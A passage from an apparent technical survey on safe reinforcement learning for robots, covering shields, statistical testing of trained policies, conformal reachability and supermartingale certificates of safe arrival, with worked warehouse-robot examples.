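The agent may also come to depend on the shield. If it proposes to drive into the stairwell and the shield makes it turn away, recording the result under the proposed action teaches it that driving into the stairwell is harmless, while recording it under the action taken teaches it nothing about the stairwell. Either way, removing the shield after training could be dangerous. The policy also adapts to a particular shield. In three of Brorholt and colleagues' tasks, reward dropped temporarily after shield updates because the agent in effect faced a different environment.

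The simplest option is to keep the shield after training, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do. Their policy can also run without a separate shield if it tracks the budget itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* instead penalises the agent whenever the shield intervenes. The agent then learns to avoid situations that trigger the shield, and the paper bounds the risk of running the final policy without it.

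## Checking a trained policy: test runs, statistical bounds and proofs

A policy that did well in training, with or without a shield, may still fail too often in use. The simplest check is to run it many times and count the failures.

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) count a test run as failed if the agent misses its goal or exceeds its safety limit. If they scored safety separately, a useless policy that ended every run early could appear perfectly safe.

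### How many runs are enough

If a policy succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance that 299 independent runs all succeed is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 per cent. For a worse policy, the chance is smaller. If all 299 runs succeed, the designer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the success probability is at least 0.99. Showing that it is at least 0.999 with the same confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure. GS and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which extends the calculation to tests with some failures.

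| Failures | Runs to support 95% success | Runs to support 99% | Runs to support 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

A policy is likely to pass only if it is much better than the requirement. A policy with a true success probability of 0.995 has a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, and one with 0.999 has a 74 per cent chance.

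The designer has to choose a row of the table before the test. Adding runs until the count looks good gives a poor policy several chances to pass. Special sequential tests allow early stopping, and *Physical AI* (2026) describes one for comparing two policies that needs up to 32 per cent fewer trials. Testing many saved policies and keeping the best one causes a similar problem. If 20 policies each succeed with probability just under 0.99, the chance that at least one of them succeeds in all 299 runs is about 64 per cent, so the chosen policy needs to be tested again on new runs.

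Tests on physical robots are often far smaller. *Physical AI* calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower limit of only 83.2 per cent on the true success rate, using a two-sided 95 per cent interval. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a comparison with 20 trials per policy in which the success rates differed by 18 percentage points. There was still a more than one in ten chance that the policy with the lower success rate was the better one.

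The same runs also provide an estimate of the discounted return. If returns lie between 0 and b, GS and colleagues' bound says that, with confidence 1 − δ,

true average return ≥ measured average − b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2N) )

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, b is 100. With 95 per cent confidence, the true average is then at most 7.1 below the measured one after 299 runs, and at most 2.2 below after 2,995 runs.

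### What the runs don't cover

The result applies only to the conditions of the test. If every run starts at a charger, the count doesn't measure how the robot behaves when someone restarts it in the middle of an aisle. For a claim about new warehouses, the number of warehouses tested matters more than the number of runs in each. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the same point about robots that have to grasp unfamiliar objects. The runs must also be independent, but *Physical AI* warns that trials on a real robot may share a setup or an operator. Even 299 runs on one dry afternoon provide little evidence of how the robot behaves on a wet floor.

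GS and colleagues test how a policy copes with changed conditions by adding random errors to the agent's observations and actions. They repeat the test at many noise levels and certify the policy only at levels where the upper limit on its failure rate is low enough. Five levels for each kind of noise give 25 combinations, and 95 per cent confidence in all the results together requires 619 failure-free runs per combination, or 15,475 in total. Noise in the actions is only a rough substitute for a real change such as a slippery floor, which can push every run in the same direction.

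If the time limit cuts off a run before the robot has crashed or arrived, the robot might have arrived later. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) leaves such runs out of its training data for this reason. In a test, however, leaving them out would hide how often the robot fails to arrive in time. If the robot arrives in 900 of 1,000 runs, never crashes and runs out of time in the other 100, the success rate is 100 per cent without the unfinished runs and 90 per cent if they count as failures. The 90 per cent figure is correct if the time limit is a real deadline, and a cautious estimate if it isn't.

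As Akshay and colleagues point out, no number of successful runs can show that a policy always arrives.

### Telling common faults apart

Arrivals, crashes and return together often show what has gone wrong.

| Fault | Arrivals | Crashes | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stands still | none | none | low |
| The policy puts off the goal | few, but more with a longer time limit | none | high |
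| The critic is too optimistic | fewer than it predicts | often more than it predicts | may look normal |
| The average hides bad start states | enough on average | concentrated in a few places | may look normal |

An agent can stand still because doing so scores best under the objective or because training failed. To find out which, the designer can write a simple policy that drives to the bay and score it with the training objective. If it scores lower than standing still, the objective is at fault, perhaps because the crash penalty is too large. If it scores higher, either the learning algorithm failed to find a better policy or a shield blocked the actions needed to reach the bay. The designer can distinguish these two causes by checking a log of the shield's interventions.

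A policy that delays reaching the goal, like that of the robot in the scanning loop, also has no crashes and few arrivals, but its return is high. If the robot leaves the loop with probability 0.001 at each step, it leaves within 100 steps in about 10 per cent of runs, within 1,000 in 63 per cent and within 5,000 in 99 per cent. A robot that is merely slow would also arrive more often with a longer step limit, so the designer should retrain the robot without the reward for scanning to tell the two cases apart. If it then drives straight to the bay, that reward caused the delay.

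An optimistic critic can still have high overall accuracy. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test states lead to success and 50 lead to failure. The critic labels 940 of the successful states correctly, but it also labels 10 of the failing states as successes. It is right in 98 per cent of cases, yet it mislabels 20 per cent of the failing states. The designer should then search for actions that succeed from those 10 states, as Hsu and colleagues did in their pursuit game. If such actions exist, the policy needs work. If a thorough search finds none, the critic's values are probably wrong.

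A policy can have a good average result and still do badly at one charger, so the designer has to test each charger separately. Testing four chargers with 299 runs each takes 1,196 runs. In a continuous space, the designer has to choose the starting regions, and the tests can still miss a small bad area inside one of them.

### Predicting where the robot could go

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, check each starting state with a learned model of the dynamics and a measured limit on its errors. Their method, ReCORS, also trains the policy to pass this check while it earns discounted reward. The check has four steps:

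1. Train a network to predict the next state, giving more weight to errors in variables that affect safety.
2. Run the policy from 1,000 random starting states and record how far the real state is from the predicted one at each step.
3. Choose error limits that should cover a whole new run of K steps with probability at least 0.9.
4. From each of 2,000 new starting states, predict K steps ahead, draw the error limit around each predicted state, and check that none of the resulting sets touches U.

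Step 3 uses conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one. Suppose the designer has 900 recorded runs and scores each by its largest error. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 901. With probability 811/901, just over 90 per cent, the new score is no larger than the 811th smallest recorded score. This bound holds for any dynamics, noise or network, but a poor model leads to large sets that nearly always touch U.

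Ma and colleagues also try a simpler version that sets a separate limit for each step and divides the permitted 10 per cent chance of error among the K steps. If the shares are equal, 1,000 recorded runs are enough for at most 100 steps. With more steps, the required rank is higher than that of the largest recorded error, so the method can't give a finite limit.

During training, another network predicts the size of the error limits, so that gradients can pass through the whole check. Training then improves both the policy's discounted return and the highest value of h in the predicted sets. K starts small and grows whenever the policy passes, or after a fixed number of training rounds.

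The final guarantee is

Pr( safe for K steps ) ≥ ( share of starts that pass − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) ) × (1 − α) × (1 − δ)

Here N is the number of starting states in step 4, α is the permitted chance that the error limits miss a run, and δ allows for randomness in the choice of starting states. In the experiments, N is 2,000, α is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. Even if every starting state passes, the guarantee is only 0.97 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.83.

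Counting failures gives a stronger bound. The 1,000 runs in step 2 already show whether the policy stays safe for K steps, and if none of them enters U, they support a safety probability of at least 99.7 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The sets add a safety result for each starting state and a signal that training can use.

The theorem also assumes that the error limits hold with probability 0.9 from every fixed starting state. Conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over starting states, so the limits could fail on every run from a rarely used charger. The agent must also observe the full state, a requirement that Ma and colleagues name as their most important open problem.

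ReCORS was tested in seven simulated settings. In CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, none of the earlier methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps, while ReCORS had one for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds at 0.05 seconds per step). In two drone tasks, RESPO and another earlier method were also safe for long horizons, but only because the drone had learned to stay roughly where it was. ReCORS earned much more reward in those tasks. The check covers only safety, not whether the policy reaches the goal.

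### A function that proves safe arrival

A certificate can cover arrival as well as safety, for runs of any length. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced one called a reach-avoid supermartingale. For a fixed policy and a required probability p below 1, it is a continuous function Z of the state that meets four conditions:

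Z(s) ≥ 0 everywhere

Z(s) ≤ 1 at every starting state

Z(s) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in U

E[ Z(s′) ] ≤ Z(s) − ε at every state outside T where Z(s) ≤ 1/(1 − p), for some fixed ε > 0

For p = 0.95, the level in the third condition is 20. The robot starts at 1 or below and drifts downwards on average, so it rarely climbs to 20. The proof makes this exact:

1. Stop each run when it enters T or when Z reaches 20, whichever comes first.
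2. Until then, Z falls by at least ε per step on average and can't become negative. As with the ranks in the section on finite data, the run therefore stops with probability 1.
3. Because Z falls on average, its average value at the stop is at most 1.
4. Let q be the chance that the run stops because Z reached 20. These runs alone contribute at least 20q to the average, so 20q ≤ 1 and q ≤ 0.05.
5. With probability at least 0.95, the run therefore enters T before Z reaches 20. Since Z is at least 20 everywhere in U, such a run has never entered U.

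Step 2 also rules out a policy that puts off its goal for ever.

For example, in the aisle beside the stairwell, "forward" advances the robot with probability 0.8 and drops it down the stairs with probability 0.05. The robot starts in cell 1, and p is 0.85, so Z must be at least 6.67 in the stairwell.

| State | Z | Average Z after one step |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 1 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 7 = 0.9 |
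| Cell 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 7 = 0.425 |
| Loading bay | 0 | no condition |
| Stairwell | 7 | no condition |

Z falls by at least 0.075 on average in both cells, which proves a success probability of at least 0.85; the true probability is 0.886. For p = 0.9, the level in the stairwell would be 10, and cell 1 would need a value of at least 1.14, which would violate the second condition.

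### How to find and check such a function

In a continuous space, Žikelić and colleagues represent Z and the policy by neural networks. A network can't be assumed to meet the conditions between its training points, so they alternate between a learner and a verifier:

1. Train an initial policy with PPO, with a reward of 1 in T and −1 in U.
2. The learner trains both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a set of sample states.
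3. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole space, using a grid.
4. If the check fails, the verifier adds the states where it failed to the learner's set and makes the grid finer. The two then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the check passes or time runs out.

To cover the states between grid points, the verifier requires a larger fall in Z at each point. Let τ be the largest distance from any state to the nearest grid point, and let L_Z, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz constants of Z, the dynamics and the policy. The verifier then requires

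E[ Z(s′) ] < Z(s) − τ × L_Z × ( L_f × (L_π + 1) + 1 )

The extra margin is the most that the difference between the two sides can change between a grid point and a nearby state. If L_Z is 5, L_f is 1 and L_π is 3, the margin is 25τ, or 0.025 at τ = 0.001. With two state variables, each with a range of 2, a grid this fine has about 4 million points, and the number again grows exponentially with the number of variables. The learner therefore also keeps the networks' Lipschitz constants low, which permits a coarser grid.

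RAPCPO's learned probability bound lacks this kind of check. But the verifier needs the exact dynamics and the noise distribution to bound E[Z(s′)]. If it runs out of time without finding a proof, the policy may still be good.

Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on three small tasks with a three-hour time limit. They compared it with a simpler method that first proves that the policy reaches the goal, then uses the resulting function to bound the risk.

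| Task | Highest proved success, arrival first | Highest proved success, both together |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | no proof | 90.4% |

In a second experiment, they started from policies with only 20 rounds of PPO training instead of 100. With the policy fixed, they found no proof for any of the three. When the learner could also change the policy, they proved 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for collision avoidance, but nothing for the pendulum. The search for a proof can therefore repair a policy that is already reasonable.

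### Larger systems and uncertain dynamics

Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, extend the idea to continuous-time systems. Their certificate can also bound the probability that the system stays in the target set after reaching it. However, they take the policy as given and check the certificate only after training it.

In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) combine training and checking. They divide the space into cells and compute an upper limit on how far the function could violate each condition anywhere in a cell. Training reduces the sum of these limits, and a sum of zero proves that the conditions hold everywhere. The algorithm splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass easily to keep the number of cells down.

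The table shows the time and number of cells needed to prove a success probability of 0.95 for one noisy system as the number of state variables varies.

| State variables | Neustroev and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 seconds, 92,911 cells | 14 seconds, 607 cells |
| 3 | out of memory | 11 minutes, 7,319 cells |
| 4 | not run | 71 minutes, 61,228 cells |
| 5 | not run | 32 hours, 342,208 cells |

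Kong and colleagues also trained policies and certificates together for four systems, again with p = 0.95. This took five minutes for a pendulum and 23 hours for a tilt-rotor aircraft model with three state variables. All the simulated test runs succeeded.

For larger systems, they check the conditions only at random states. With 100,000 samples and ten state variables, they can be nearly certain that the conditions hold on all but 0.13 per cent of the state space, as measured by the distribution they sample from. This check took under ten seconds, but it doesn't prove a success probability, because the remaining states could lie where most runs pass. For example, 0.13 per cent of a 1,000-square-metre warehouse floor is 1.3 square metres, which could cover a doorway that most runs go through.

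All these proofs require known dynamics. Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, relax this requirement slightly by allowing unknown parameters within a stated range, such as the friction of a floor. They treat each parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, so a single certificate covers every value in the range. Their algorithms handle only dynamics that polynomials can describe, and they test them on random walks. The policy may also depend on the parameters, and the robot would then have to measure the friction before using the policy.

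### Using the value function as the proof

Searching for a separate certificate may be unnecessary if ordinary reinforcement learning already produces one. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that it can, for policies that succeed with probability 1. Suppose the robot stays in the bay once it arrives, and receives a reward of 1 at every step there and 0 elsewhere. Outside the bay, the Bellman equation is V^π(s) = γ E[ V^π(s′) ], so

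E[ V^π(s′) ] = V^π(s) / γ

The value therefore rises on average at every step until the robot arrives. Since V^π can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), the function

W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − V^π(s)

is never negative and falls on average until the goal. If the robot needs at most H steps on average from any state it can visit, W falls by at least γ^(H−1) per step. For γ = 0.99 and H = 100, that is 0.37.

To include safety, the designer must also show that the robot never leaves a region free of unsafe states. The reward above requires the designer to know where the robot stays permanently. A second reward design penalises each step before success, and requires only the task itself and a limit on the average number of those steps.

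Abate and colleagues tested both designs on a 20 × 20 grid with slippery movement. For each of eight tasks, they took one policy that always succeeds and one that doesn't. The resulting functions passed the check for every successful policy and for none of the others. However, they computed the values exactly and left continuous spaces to future work.

A neural network's errors could easily invalidate the proof. An error of e in each value can change the fall in W by up to 2e, so in the example with a fall of 0.37, errors must stay below 0.185, although the values can reach 100. Checking the fall also requires the transition probabilities, even if the agent learned the values without them. Neither route to the bay succeeds with probability 1, so this method can't certify either.

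### Testing on related tasks

Subramanian and colleagues use a certificate to measure how well an agent copes with new tasks. In one experiment, a car has to drive round an obstacle to a goal, and each new task moves the start or the goal a little further. They train the certificate, a network, on example runs from the first few tasks. Its output has to be non-negative at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and it has to fall at every step until the goal and from one task to the next. They then run an agent on unseen tasks and measure the share of states that violate these conditions.

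Across simulated cars and robot arms, agents with fewer violations solved more of the unseen tasks. Obstacles made the tasks much harder, and some agents violated the conditions at over 90 per cent of states. The link between violations and failure is partly a result of the scoring, which counts every step after a collision as a violation. An agent that takes a good route unlike the examples could also score badly.

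The evaluation still requires running the agent on the new tasks, which already shows whether it solves them. The violations also help show where a run goes wrong, but they don't prove anything about the agent's success probability. The method assumes deterministic dynamics.

### What each check requires and proves

| Check | What it requires | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 runs without a failure | independent runs under realistic conditions | at least 99% success on average over the tested starts, within the time limit, with 95% confidence |
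| Conformal reachability | recorded runs, the full state at each step | a lower bound on the chance of staying safe for K steps |
| Reach-avoid supermartingale, checked everywhere | exact dynamics and noise | success with probability at least p from every starting state, without a deadline |
| The same conditions at random states | exact dynamics and noise | the conditions hold on most of the state space |
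| Value function as a certificate | transition probabilities, a limit on average arrival time | success with probability 1 |
| Certificate-guided evaluation | example runs from related tasks | a ranking of agents |

A designer who has a proof still needs test runs, because the proof doesn't give the discounted return and applies to the real robot only if the model is right. Suppose a certificate proves a success probability of 0.95, but the robot fails in 10 of its first 60 real runs. At 0.95, the designer should expect about three failures, and ten or more would occur in fewer than one in a thousand sets of 60 runs. The model behind the proof is then almost certainly wrong.
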